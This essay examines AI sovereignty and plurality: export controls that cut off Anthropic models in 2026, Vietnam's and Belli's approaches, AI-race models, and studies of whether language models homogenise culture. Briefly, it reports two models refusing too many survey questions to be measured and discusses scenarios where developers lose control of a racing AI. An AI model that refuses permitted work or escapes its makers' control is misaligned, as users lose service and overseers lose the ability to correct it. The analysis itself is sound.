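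The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, describes this as the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model. The order may not have been lawful. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, points out that the Commerce Department cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, yet restricted foreigners from every country. Users also receive only the model's answers, not its weights or code, so it is doubtful that Anthropic was exporting the model to them. Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told a congressional committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

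On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed access to Mythos to resume for a list of approved organisations, and reserved the right to change the list "at any time". On the same day OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but gave it only to a small group of partners. The Next Web (2026) reported that there were about twenty, each approved by the government. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) attributes the limit to a government request and objects to making this kind of process the long-term default, partly because it keeps the best tools from users and partners abroad.

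The government lifted the controls on both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day with a stricter filter for cybersecurity requests. Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos, including for its international partners. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after more government testing. A source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI permission, but according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), a White House official said no such permission was "required or granted". Lutnick had written a week earlier that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable. Fable had been under a formal order and GPT-5.6 under a request, but a customer abroad could hardly have predicted from these statements when the next model would be available.

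### What the cut-off shows about dependence

The shutdown alarmed European politicians. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, who compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls such infrastructure can unplug it. *Dependence Day?* (French AI and Digital Council, 2026) called for more European computing power, models and engineers. The politicians were right that access can be cut off, since the United States did this to close allies, without warning and over a concern it did not explain to them.

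The damage is harder to establish. A British member of parliament complained that hospitals had suddenly lost Fable, but it had been on sale for only three days, so no hospital can have depended on it for much. Anthropic's older models and its competitors' models still worked. Losing every American model for a year would be far more serious, but the June episode gives little evidence of how likely that is.

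Americans lost access too, so any remote system with one owner carries this risk, even in the owner's own country. But the French, unlike Americans, cannot vote out the government that made the decision, so for them the cut-off is a problem of self-government as well as access.

Hosting Fable in a Paris data centre would not have kept it available to a customer with no other model, because the licence requirement covered re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. A downloaded open-weight model would have kept working, as would software that could switch to another supplier. Greenberg Traurig advised companies to find every program that used the suspended models and disable or reroute it. A firm that had prepared for this would have lost some quality but very little service.

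If a country lost access to US models, the drop in quality would depend on what Winter-Levy calls the "frontier premium", the gap between the best AI systems and open or cheap alternatives. If the gap is small, a cut-off is a nuisance. If it is large and AI is improving quickly, Winter-Levy expects Washington to be both able and motivated to restrict its best models. Some countries could then protect themselves by making something that the United States needs. Taiwan's investment in semiconductors in the early 1980s shows how well this strategy can work. Even a country that never trains a model can therefore have good reason to build a strong position in one small part of the chip industry, to secure its access to AI.

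None of this is evidence about cultural diversity. The Commerce Department acted on users' nationality and the model's ability to find software flaws, not on the values in Fable's answers. Fable would still have become unavailable that Friday evening even if it could have answered faithfully from every moral tradition in the world. When foreign users regained access, they got the same advice about elderly parents as before. A government that responded to the cut-off by building an exact copy of Fable on its own soil would have secure access but no more cultural diversity.

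### Vietnam's third stack

During the Cold War, India, Yugoslavia, Egypt and many newly independent countries called themselves non-aligned because they refused to join either the American or the Soviet bloc. Dang Nguyen applies the idea to computing. A country practises "infrastructural nonalignment" when it takes parts of its AI stack from rival powers, assembles them itself and governs the result under its own law. Nguyen calls Vietnam's version a "third stack".

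Its main builder is FPT, one of the country's largest technology companies. In June 2025 FPT's chairman, Truong Gia Binh, launched a national AI alliance with a wartime slogan about independence and freedom. He promised to open the company's language models, cloud and training data to any Vietnamese partner. The first two columns below follow Nguyen's description of what FPT has assembled, and the third is an inference from how each part works.

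| Layer | What FPT uses | What a foreign supplier could still withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Thousands of Nvidia processors (United States) | New chips, replacements and software support |
| Data centres and cloud | FPT's own AI Factory and Smart Cloud, with some Japanese money | Further investment |
| Base models | DeepSeek-R1 (China) and Llama 3.3 (United States), which customers can retrain | Later versions, but not the copies FPT already has |
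| Applications | FPT's tools for adapting and running models | Updates to the Nvidia toolkit that FPT builds on |
| Governance | Vietnam's 2025 law on the digital technology industry | Nothing |

This arrangement gives Vietnam fairly secure access to models. If the US and China both stopped releasing them, FPT's customers could keep using the ones they have. Expanding would be harder, because nobody in Vietnam makes chips that could replace Nvidia's. Licences are also a limit, since a bank in Hanoi could run a model on its own servers but have no right to sell a service based on it.

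Nguyen makes the larger claim that the third stack gives Vietnam the power to decide what machines there can perceive and what counts as knowledge, because Vietnam declines to rent its models from American or Chinese companies. This claim is too strong for most of FPT's stack. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama got nearly all their knowledge from text that their Chinese and American developers chose, and FPT's customers can only adjust the trained models. PhoGPT fits the claim better because Vietnamese developers chose its training text.

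Some of the third stack's products have little to do with culture. FPT's software arm worked with a Californian start-up and the Japanese company Tokyo Electron on SemiKong, a version of Llama for the semiconductor industry. An engineer in Texas would want the same answers from it as an engineer in Vietnam. According to Nguyen, SemiKong does better than general models on the industry's tasks. The project also gives Vietnam influence in a valuable trade.

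Local ownership can also be temporary. In April 2025 the American chip company Qualcomm bought MovianAI, a Vietnamese developer of generative AI. Nguyen treats the sale as a warning that foreign investment can absorb the skills it was supposed to build. A country that wants lasting control may therefore need rules about who can buy its AI companies, but such rules would make the companies less attractive to the investors they need.

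### Belli's framework

Vietnam's approach is improvised and would be hard for other countries to copy. Luca Belli, whose research group at FGV Law School in Rio de Janeiro studies AI policy in the BRICS countries, proposes a more systematic way to decide what to control. In *Operationalizing AI Sovereignty Through Agency, Interoperability, and Openness* (2026), he argues that most countries cannot be self-sufficient. He asks instead whether a country can still make choices that matter, such as changing supplier, setting conditions, adapting a system or helping to write international rules.

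Belli's framework, Key AI Sovereignty Enablers, has eight layers. Data, models, hardware and energy (with the minerals that hardware needs) are usual parts of the AI stack. He adds internet connections, people's skills, cybersecurity and AI safety frameworks. Connections matter because a phone company can exempt a few apps from data charges and so, in practice, choose which AI assistant its poorer customers use. Skills matter because a ministry that cannot inspect or modify an open model depends on whoever can.

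Belli applies three principles to these layers. The first is agency, the ability to choose for oneself while still depending on others. In hardware, for example, he recommends securing a useful place in the global supply chain and leaving most of the manufacturing to others.

Interoperability, the second pillar, means that parts from different suppliers work together, so a customer can replace one without rebuilding the rest. A hospital that stores its records in a standard format can move them to a new cloud, which one company's private format may prevent. Belli recognises that common standards achieve little without another supplier to move to, so he also wants governments to help alternatives develop.

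The third pillar is openness, which includes reusable code, transparent models and public institutions that look after shared data. Belli cautions that large companies often build open components into closed products and keep most of the profit, and that a country that uses open models without understanding them is still dependent.

Belli turns the pillars into three questions for any project that calls itself sovereign. Does it increase the country's ability to make independent choices? Does it reduce lock-in to one supplier? Does it preserve openness without creating new vulnerabilities? A government that pays for a "sovereign cloud" in its capital city but runs a single closed American model there fails the first two tests, and would have lost its model on 12 June. Belli calls such projects "sovereignty-washing". A cheaper project to make public software work with any of three models passes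 both tests, even if all three models are foreign.

The questions are useful, but they don't settle how much a government should pay for more choice, or what it should do when the pillars conflict. Belli warns that open, interconnected systems can give attackers a way in if a country's cyber defences are weak. A small country may also lack the power to impose interoperability, because a foreign supplier would lose little by leaving its market. Belli proposes that countries pool computing power, buy jointly and agree on standards, with help from development banks. He expects the main difficulty to be sustaining this cooperation between unequal partners. Cooperation also limits each country's agency, because a country that shares a data centre has to share decisions about who uses it and for what.

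Brookings (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, which it calls "managed interdependence", and recommends that governments list their dependencies at each layer before deciding which to reduce. Both approaches are best suited to questions of access and self-government. Belli includes adaptation to local languages and cultures under agency, but none of his layers covers rules for how models behave, so a country could pass all his tests with models that give the same advice as everyone else's.

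### Offers from Beijing, Washington, New Delhi and Paris

Several powers are competing to help countries that cannot build everything themselves. At a summit of BRICS+, the enlarged group around Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, Xi Jinping proposed that members develop open-source AI together, with pooled computing power, shared base models and joint training programmes. The Hindustan Times editorial describing the plan calls it compelling because using a closed American model is like renting, while using an open-weight model is closer to owning.

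The editorial then rejects the plan, arguing that Chinese law requires models to serve the state's aims and that a project led by Beijing could not escape this. That is too strong, because a member could download a shared model, retrain it and run it where Chinese law does not apply. But the objection is fair for the pooled computing power, since whoever operates the machines may be able to see the data and decide who gets to use them. China also has plenty to gain if dozens of countries build on its models, because their engineers will learn Chinese tools and Chinese companies will have a ready market.

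The editorial prefers an Indian and French proposal for AI that is independent of the big technology powers and based on democratic values, with open-access infrastructure and privacy-protecting data sharing. This offer's aims best match the argument from self-government. But an Indian newspaper is praising an Indian policy here, and the editorial does not mention who would pay or whose chips the partners would use. France also has a commercial interest, because Mistral, the European Union's most credible AI developer, would benefit if more governments looked for a supplier outside the United States and China.

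In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete American AI packages, from chips and cloud services to models and applications. The United States also leads Pax Silica, an alliance that includes Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Israel and aims to secure the supply of semiconductors and counter Chinese AI. Nolan describes the alliance as an attempt to lock allies into American infrastructure. American analysts can be frank about the motive. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* starts from the premise that the country's lead gives it a narrow, and probably shrinking, opportunity to shape how AI spreads abroad.

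The United States offers the best models and chips, but the department that promotes these exports also cut off Fable. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Nolan that using this control may give Washington more leverage for a while and then drive allies to reduce their dependence. Chinese open-weight models are safer in this one respect because nobody can recall a downloaded copy, but Beijing could stop the release of better ones.

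A country can accept more than one offer. India belongs to BRICS, joined Pax Silica in February 2026 and is working with France on the alternative to both. This is non-alignment in Nguyen's sense, and it leaves India with other partners if one withdraws. India can do this partly because every supplier wants its 1.4 billion people as customers. Laos, with fewer than eight million people, has much less bargaining power.

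## How the argument differs from arguments about an AI race

People often discuss regional AI as part of an "AI race" between the United States and China, because the two compete to supply countries like India and Laos. Arguments about a race are about who will arrive first and how fast to go. People who make them assume that the competitors are on the same path and that the winner gets a prize the others mostly miss. Supporters of the plural-path view question whether there is only one path.

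People who want the United States to speed up and people who want every country to slow down disagree about the race, but both may assume that all AI development leads to the same kind of machine. Someone who rejects that assumption may still expect a race, because countries with different aims can compete for the same chips, engineers and customers.

### The case for racing

In July 2025 the Trump administration published "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan", which lists more than 90 federal actions. Ford (2025) notes in *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* that the plan treats AI dominance as a foundation of American national security. According to the government's *AI Action Plan* page, whoever has the largest AI "ecosystem" will set global standards and gain broad economic and security benefits. The plan compares this contest to the space race (quoted in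 Asia Times). Trump says in the document that breakthroughs could "reshape the global balance of power" (quoted in GovCIO's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*).

The claim about standards is plausible. If most of the world's developers build on American chips and models, American companies will choose the formats and tools, and latecomers will have to adopt them or pay to convert. A Chinese analysis from Fudan University likewise describes American policy as moving from denying China particular technologies to competing for dominance over the global AI ecosystem. This kind of race has no fixed end, but winning it would leave other countries with fewer paths, because they would be running on the winner's stack. Supporters of the plural-path view therefore have a reason to care about the race even if they don't want to enter it.

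Some people go further and argue that one country could gain a decisive lead. Once AI is good enough to do AI research, each generation would help to build the next one faster. A country slightly ahead at that point would pull away from its rivals, then turn its lead into military power they could not match. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, oppose racing but take this possibility seriously. They cite an estimate by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse that a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely unless countries agree to slow down. At that rate, a one-year lead would be worth ten years of progress at the old speed. Some analysts fear that the leader could then find and destroy its rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, leaving it without a nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James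 Fearon replies that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the available countermeasures, and others expect spies to steal any advantage quickly.

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in June 2024 that the United States should race partly for the sake of safety. He reasoned that a country with a year's lead can spend six months making its system safe and still come first, while a country two weeks ahead can't. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumed China would not attack before the United States succeeded, and that the US government would choose to use its lead for safety. They add that an American monopoly could help a dictator at home. In their view, racing brings three dangers: the rival may win, the competition may start a war, and the winner may lose control of what it has built, in which case coming first is worth nothing.

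Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence, at least in public. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that "US-associated actors" constructed and promoted almost all of the story that China is racing. Washington has not consistently behaved like a competitor in such a race either, since it has allowed Nvidia to ship its powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions. But Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel forced to race if Americans keep insisting that it already is.

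### Electricity, cars and stealth bombers

The blogger Scott Alexander thinks most talk of an AI race is confused. In Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, he notes that Thomas Edison may have won the race for electricity and got rich, but his descendants do not rule the world, and every developed country now has electricity. Karl Benz and Henry Ford got rich from cars, yet Toyota is as important today as their companies. The pioneers of computing lived in Britain and the United States, but chip manufacturing is now centred in Taiwan.

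A country either had nuclear weapons or did not, but when the United States built stealth bombers, its enemies had planes that were only slightly worse. Alexander thinks AI is like the stealth bomber unless it can improve itself so fast that a rival suddenly finds itself hopelessly behind. If that happened, he thinks, nobody would have time to check that the system still did what its makers wanted, and the makers would probably lose control of it. So people who believe in the urgent race should worry most about safety, and those who want to ignore safety because they see AI as an ordinary technology have no such race to win.

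This is a good reply to people who make both claims at once. But AI could also speed up research gradually, over several years, and still fast enough for a lead to keep growing. Alexander doubted there would be a sudden jump because computing power limits progress. Rendall and colleagues think the slower process may already have begun, given how much AI engineering now depends on AI coding agents. Even a short lead can matter in some kinds of conflict, since an attacker only has to find a software flaw before the defender does. Alexander himself makes an exception for particular military technologies in wartime.

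Alexander's examples don't support the plural-path view. Developed countries all ended up with much the same electrical systems, apart from plugs and voltages, and their cars are even more alike. Both technologies converged without much of a race, so someone could accept everything Alexander says and expect AI to converge too.

### Four combinations

A country can take a different path and still be racing. In *China's AI Strategy*, the Chinese scholar Di describes the United States as seeking the "singularity" as if it were divine enlightenment, while China builds specialised systems that bring practical returns. He also describes China's open-source models as a way to draw foreign developers and the Global South into its sphere of influence, and compares this tactic to Mao's strategy of encircling the cities from the countryside in order to capture them. In Di's account, China has a different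 idea of what AI is for but still means to beat the United States.

| | Racing | Not racing |
|---|---|---|
| **One path** | America's AI Action Plan: build the largest AI ecosystem and set the standards for everyone | MAGIC: one international organisation builds the most advanced AI and nobody else may |
| **Many paths** | Di's account of China's strategy: build practical AI and win over the world's developers with open models | Te Hiku Media: build tools for one language under its community's own rules |

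Te Hiku has a reason to hurry, because many of the best Māori speakers are old. It would have the same deadline even if no other company were working on speech recognition.

The phrase "sovereign AI" can describe projects in more than one of these cells. One government may want a model that its courts and schools can use in the national language. Another may want a domestic copy of the leading American model, test it on the same benchmarks and announce its ranking. The second government has entered the race, and if it succeeds, it will be another competitor on the same path. A government may well want both kinds of project and spend most of its money on the second because a ranking is easier to show to voters.

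An international project like MAGIC would have no need to race if it had no rival, but that requires every country capable of building advanced AI to join or stop. China is not among the nine founders of Forethought's "Intelsat for AGI", so unless China accepted the terms, that project would include more countries but still be racing China. Rendall and colleagues compare such plans with the 1946 proposals to put atomic energy under international control, and expect some of the same obstacles. The Soviet Union rejected the American proposal and tested its own bomb three years later.

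### A model of cutting corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of a race in which developers can get ahead by being careless. Each of *n* teams has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). A team's score is *c − s*, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That team's project then succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability *1 − s*.

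A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If another team succeeds, it gets *1 − e*, where *e* is "enmity". At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for an equilibrium, a level of safety that no team wants to change if the others keep to it.

The simplest case is the one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by *μ*. Winning instead of letting someone else win is worth *s × e*. On the other hand, the team has a 1 in *n* chance of winning anyway, and its AI would then be slightly more dangerous. The gain and the loss balance when *s × e / μ* = 1/*n*, so each team chooses

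*s = μ / (e × n)*

or total safety if this comes to more than 1. The chance of disaster is *1 − s*. With *μ* set to 1, so that skill can make as much difference as dropping every precaution, the formula gives these chances of disaster:

| Number of teams | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0% |
| 5 | 80% | 60% |
| 10 | 90% | 80% |

A larger *μ* makes the race safer, because teams gain less by cutting corners when skill matters more. Less enmity between teams also makes it safer, and in this case more teams make the race more dangerous.

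Less obviously, more information can make disaster more likely. If all the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader cuts its precautions just enough to stop the runner-up from overtaking it, which means cutting them a lot when the two are close. With two teams, enmity 1 and *μ* = 1, the chance of disaster rises from 50 per cent to about 67 per cent.

If each team knows only its own capability, more teams sometimes reduce the risk. Only weak teams take chances in this case, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. At enmity 0.5 and *μ* = 5, the formula gives a 3 per cent chance of disaster with two teams and 1.3 per cent with five. At *μ* = 1, five teams are riskier than two, with a 72 per cent chance of disaster compared with 56 per cent.

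A world of regional AI projects might have less enmity. If Vietnam expects to go on running its own systems by its own rules whoever builds the most powerful model, it has less to fear from another country's success. But it might also have more teams. When nobody knows the teams' capabilities, the risk depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams (*e × n*), so going from two teams to ten leaves the risk unchanged only if enmity falls to a fifth of what it was. Regional ownership alone seems unlikely to reduce enmity that much.

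However, *n* counts only the teams trying to build the first powerful AI. Te Hiku's speech recogniser does not increase *n*, and neither does a Vietnamese bank that adapts another developer's released model, but ten regions each trying to train the world's most capable model would add ten. So the race model gives a reason to worry about plural AI at the frontier, but hardly any reason to worry about regional data, behaviour rules or applications.

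The model has one score and one winner, so it assumes that all teams are on a single path and cannot show that they are. It also assumes that every team is equally hostile to every other, although Washington would mind a French success much less than a Chinese one. Armstrong and colleagues used the model to find out what makes a race more or less dangerous, so its percentages are not forecasts.

### When hurrying pays

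The effect of a plural world on a race is easier to see in a smaller calculation, with invented numbers. Suppose the prize is worth *V* to the winner. The loser can still copy or buy much of the technology, but forfeits a share *r* of the prize, so winning is worth *r × V* more than losing. If hurrying raises a country's chance of winning by *d* and costs it *c* in money and danger, then hurrying pays when

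*d × r × V > c*

Suppose *d* is 0.2, *V* is 100 and *c* is 10. If the loser forfeits everything (*r* = 1), hurrying brings an expected gain of 20, which is twice *c*. If the loser forfeits only 40 per cent (*r* = 0.4), the expected gain is 8, which is less than *c*, so the country does better not to hurry. The expected gain equals *c* when *r* = 0.5.

In these terms, Alexander argues that *r* is usually low. Countries that came late to electricity still got nearly all of its benefits. Plural paths could lower *r* further, because a country that mainly wants AI for its own hospitals and courts loses little when someone else is first to build AI for a different purpose. Washington's plan raises *r*, because every other country stands to lose more by coming second if the winner intends to set everyone's standards.

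Military advantage can keep *r* high however different the paths are. A government that expects the winner to be able to disarm it stands to lose nearly everything, even if it has a chatbot that understands its culture, so it will hurry if it can.

People can also lower *r* by agreement. One such agreement is a windfall clause, in which developers promise to give away a large part of any enormous profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on Armstrong and colleagues' model to study these clauses. Such promises suit companies better than armies, because rivals can't share military superiority the way they can share profits.

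*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives a more detailed model, in which the effect of the prize can be separated from the effect of the number of competitors. It covers the period from when AI automates machine-learning engineering to when it surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three companies racing for a commercial prize get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. If a lottery awarded the prize, so that speed didn't affect who won it, the same three companies would take 55 months, with a 12 per cent chance of catastrophe. If one common rule set the pace for all of them, they would take 69 months, with a 6 per cent chance.

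In Gan's main case, the chance of catastrophe also rises with the number of companies, from 53 per cent with two racing companies to 81 per cent with four. But three companies that are not racing are much safer in this model than two that are, so having many companies and having a race are separate dangers.

These figures illustrate a mechanism and do not estimate the real risk. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose how strongly the prize rewards speed so that the companies would race at the assumed pace. The companies also hurry because each bears only part of the danger it creates. If every company first had to count all the danger from its own research, the risk would fall to 33 per cent, and ending the contest for the prize would then lower it to 6 per cent. All the companies are in one country and want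 the same thing, so the model leaves out foreign rivals and plural aims.

Gan also finds that the companies would slow to the common pace if each published its discoveries immediately. Companies that share all their methods cannot get ahead of one another, so they have no reason to race. This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' warning about information, which concerns teams that know only each other's scores and so learn how close the race is. Real open-weight releases fall between these two cases, because developers often publish late and keep their newest research private. China's open models may therefore spread the benefits of AI, and so lower *r*, without stopping the companies that make them from racing.

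Governments may also rush AI development when weighing the risks and benefits would favour going slower. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing how long the race would last. Their attitudes to risk did not fully explain their unsafe choices, which also depended on early events in the race, the opponent's choices and the fear of falling behind. The result may not apply to governments, but it is a reason for politicians to be careful about telling voters that their country is losing.

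### Do the three blocs have different goals?

The picture of a single track would be wrong, whatever the models implied, if the United States, China and Europe already wanted different things from AI. Three researchers at South China Normal University, Lin Jingyu, Hua Pei and Ying Guang-Guo, think the blocs are diverging. ScienceBlog's *Three AI Superpowers Are Developing Incompatible Technologies That May Never Converge* says they compared policy documents from Washington, Beijing and Brussels with benchmark scores for 13 models, data on chip supply, patents and nearly 500,000 research papers. They conclude that the United States is optimising for fast innovation, China for deployment at scale, and Europe for governance and safeguards. They expect the differences to last because chip factories take three to five years to build and research cultures take decades.

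Most of this evidence is about policies and capacities, which can differ between countries that have the same goal. The benchmark scores put every model on one scale out of 100. OpenAI's GPT-4 got 95, Anthropic's Claude 3 got 94, the Chinese Qwen2.5 got 90 and the French Mistral Large 2 got 89. Companies have since replaced all of these models, but the larger problem is that a single scale can measure each bloc's progress but not whether the blocs have different goals. If anything, the similar scores suggest that developers in all three blocs were trying to build the same thing.

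The chip data have a similar weakness. China's leading manufacturer makes chips with a 7-nanometre process, while Taiwan's TSMC has reached 3 nanometres, which means smaller and more efficient circuits. American export controls partly explain the gap. Chinese developers have responded by designing models that need less computing power, but engineers who are short of chips will do this regardless of what their government thinks AI is for.

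The policy documents are better evidence, because governments state their aims in them. China's "AI Plus" initiative of August 2025 aims for 70 per cent adoption of AI across manufacturing by 2027, and a country whose main goal was superintelligence would probably choose a different target. But factory automation may also be a way to gain the same economic and military strength that Washington wants for itself. *China's AI Policies* (2026), a draft comparison with American policy, finds that the two countries have comparable ambitions for scale and international reach but different drivers and measures of success.

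China's preference for practical AI may also reflect what it does well. Sinification's *China's AI Path and the Needham Question* introduces the work of Huang Ping, who accepts that China cares more about applications and the United States more about AGI. Huang adds that China's innovation system still has weaknesses despite heavy state investment in basic research. A country that is better at improving inventions than at making them has a good reason to focus on applications, even if it would also like to make the breakthrough.

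Europe similarly emphasizes rules because it has little control over the technology but can still write laws about it. According to The Loop's *Who moves next in the global AI race?*, European investment funds put $6.8 billion into local AI companies in 2025 and almost as much, $6.21 billion, into American ones. Analysts also expect that the European Union will neither fund nor own the first of Europe's very large AI data centres. The European approach is not purely plural, since officials in Brussels hope that multinational companies will follow European rules everywhere, as many did with data protection.

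Chinese companies' small, specialised AI systems could reflect a different goal or a shortage of advanced chips. If the companies kept building such systems once they had all the advanced chips they wanted, that would be strong evidence of a different goal. If they instead trained the largest general models they could, their present efficiency would look like a response to scarcity. Lin, Hua and Ying's comparison of existing policies and products shows that the blocs govern and support AI differently, but it cannot show whether they have different goals.

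Their proposal, "managed pluralism", is more useful than their evidence for divergence. They want the three blocs to agree on minimum standards that let their systems work together, share a programme of safety research, and allow controlled scientific exchange on non-sensitive subjects. They think the next two or three years will largely decide whether this happens, and fear that if it doesn't, only a serious accident or a political crisis will bring the blocs together. None of these measures requires the blocs to have different goals. Competitors with the same goal need common safety standards at least as much, though they may find it harder to agree on them.

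## Whether shared AI systems make cultures more alike

Many supporters of the plural path worry less about governments' goals than about how ordinary people are affected when they all use the same few AI systems. Arthur Mensch of Mistral has expressed this worry. It can be tested, unlike most of the claims about ethics.

Homogenisation means that people or outputs become more alike through use of the same systems. The claim that AI is homogenising the world's cultures usually combines three others: that models answer more like some populations than others, that different companies' models give much the same answers, and that people who use models become more alike. None of these implies the next. A model could give typically American advice without changing Indian users, because they ignore it. Every model could compare time to a river without expressing any one nation's view. A model with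 Indian values could still lead millions of Indians to write much the same essay about Diwali.

### Whose opinions models give

The World Values Survey asks people in about 120 countries about religion, family, politics and much else. Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used ten of its questions to draw a map of the world's values. One axis runs from traditional values, such as religious faith and obedience, to secular ones. The other runs from "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first, to "self-expression" values, such as tolerance and political participation. Researchers put the same questions to a model, turn its answers into a position on the map, and measure how far it is from each country:

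*distance = √((x₁ − x₂)² + (y₁ − y₂)²)*

In 2024 Tao and colleagues found that five of OpenAI's GPT models fell near the English-speaking and Protestant European countries on this map. Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, repeated the test with 88 countries and twelve models, including several from China and one built for Arabic speakers. Two models refused too many questions to be placed on the map. The other ten, Chinese models included, fell in its self-expression half. This supports the claim of a Western lean, but only loosely, because that half covers a large area and two of the Chinese models were also far more secular than the rest.

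The models' exact positions are much less reliable. When Nguyen and Ahmad changed only the tone of their instructions, from neutral to friendly or combative, one model moved by 2.4 units, comparable to the distance between countries. In 49 of 117 combinations of model and question, rewording and chance made more difference than the choice of model. Claims that a model is, say, more Danish than Dutch are therefore unreliable.

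Most of those models were small or old. In *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026) tested four newer ones: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and China's Qwen3.6-Plus. They asked each model to estimate how "a population of adults" would answer, without naming a country, and compared the estimates with surveys from 40 countries. On their version of the map, which has a different scale, the estimates were on average 0.49 to 0.62 units from a country's real position. The average country is only 0.40 units from the centre, so a model that always gave the world average would have done better.

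However, guessing public opinion is a different task from giving advice. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested three models on ten personal dilemmas like the care-home case, including ones about arranged marriage, an eldest child's move abroad and a career that parents oppose. The users supposedly came from ten countries. Two other AI models rated each of the 840 answers from 1 (putting the group first) to 5 (putting the individual first), and the paper compared these ratings with local survey answers on a related subject. The advice was on average 0.76 points more individualist than the survey answers, with a gap of 1.85 points for Nigeria and 0.82 for India. But advice about challenging a manager was slightly more deferential than the surveys would predict.

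The direction of this result is more believable than its size. The two AI judges agreed only moderately, and the survey questions are a rough match for the dilemmas. For example, Jeripity Venkata used attitudes to divorce as the standard for advice on arranged marriage, but someone who disapproves of divorce might still tell a friend not to marry a man she dislikes.

### Different models, similar answers

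Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, tested whether models are alike even when they come from different companies. They had more than 70 models from many companies answer 100 open-ended requests that people had made to chatbots, with each model answering each request fifty times.

The comparison used embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 when they point in the same direction and about 0 when the texts have nothing in common. Answers from the same model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Between different models, the average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. China's DeepSeek-V3 was almost as close to OpenAI's GPT-4o (0.81) as to Qwen, another Chinese model (0.82). When asked to describe a line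 of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

Jiang and colleagues compared these numbers with the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which is between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same request will be much more similar than that. Metaphors of time as a river and time as a thief contain different ideas, but such pairs typically score about 0.7, and between 20 and 32 per cent of them score above 0.8. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61 per cent of all pairs scored above 0.8, even with a setting meant to increase variety. The effect is therefore real but much smaller than the original comparison suggests. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge in the current version of their paper that unrelated answers are not a matched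 baseline.

Answers from people would be a better baseline. People have compared time to a river since Heraclitus and might do so nearly as often as the models. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect such answers in a small pilot, but suspected that AI had written most of the submissions. In their own test of 15 newer models, 80 per cent of metaphors about time included a river, but time was among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried.

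They also found an easy way to increase variety. When they told the models to write as a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea's share of the answers they could classify fell from 48 to about 35 per cent. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, so the instruction mainly made the most common idea less dominant.

A country that buys from both an American and a Chinese company may therefore get less variety than it expects. But the requests in *Artificial Hivemind* were all in English, and most were for creative writing. Two models that write the same advertisement for a phone case might still give different answers about what a son owes his mother, especially if one user asks in Chinese and the other in English.

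### What happens to people's writing

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) report the best-known experiment on users in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. They recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans online, each of whom had lived in only one country. Everyone wrote four short texts in English: one each about a favourite food, celebrity and festival, and an email asking the boss for two weeks' leave. They randomly assigned some participants to write alone and others to write with GPT-4o, which suggested up to ten words whenever the writer paused. Participants could accept a suggestion by pressing the tab key.

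The Indians used the suggestions more. About 53 per cent of the characters in their texts came from the AI, compared with 42 per cent for the Americans. The Indians also had to edit suggestions more often and gained less speed from each one they accepted.

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity of Indian and American texts | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| How often a program could tell the writer's country, all texts | 90.6% | 83.5% |
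| The same, emails only | 82.9% | 60% |
| Indians who chose an Indian public figure | 13 of 24 | 16 of 36 |
| Indians who chose Christmas as their festival | 3 of 24 | 5 of 36 |

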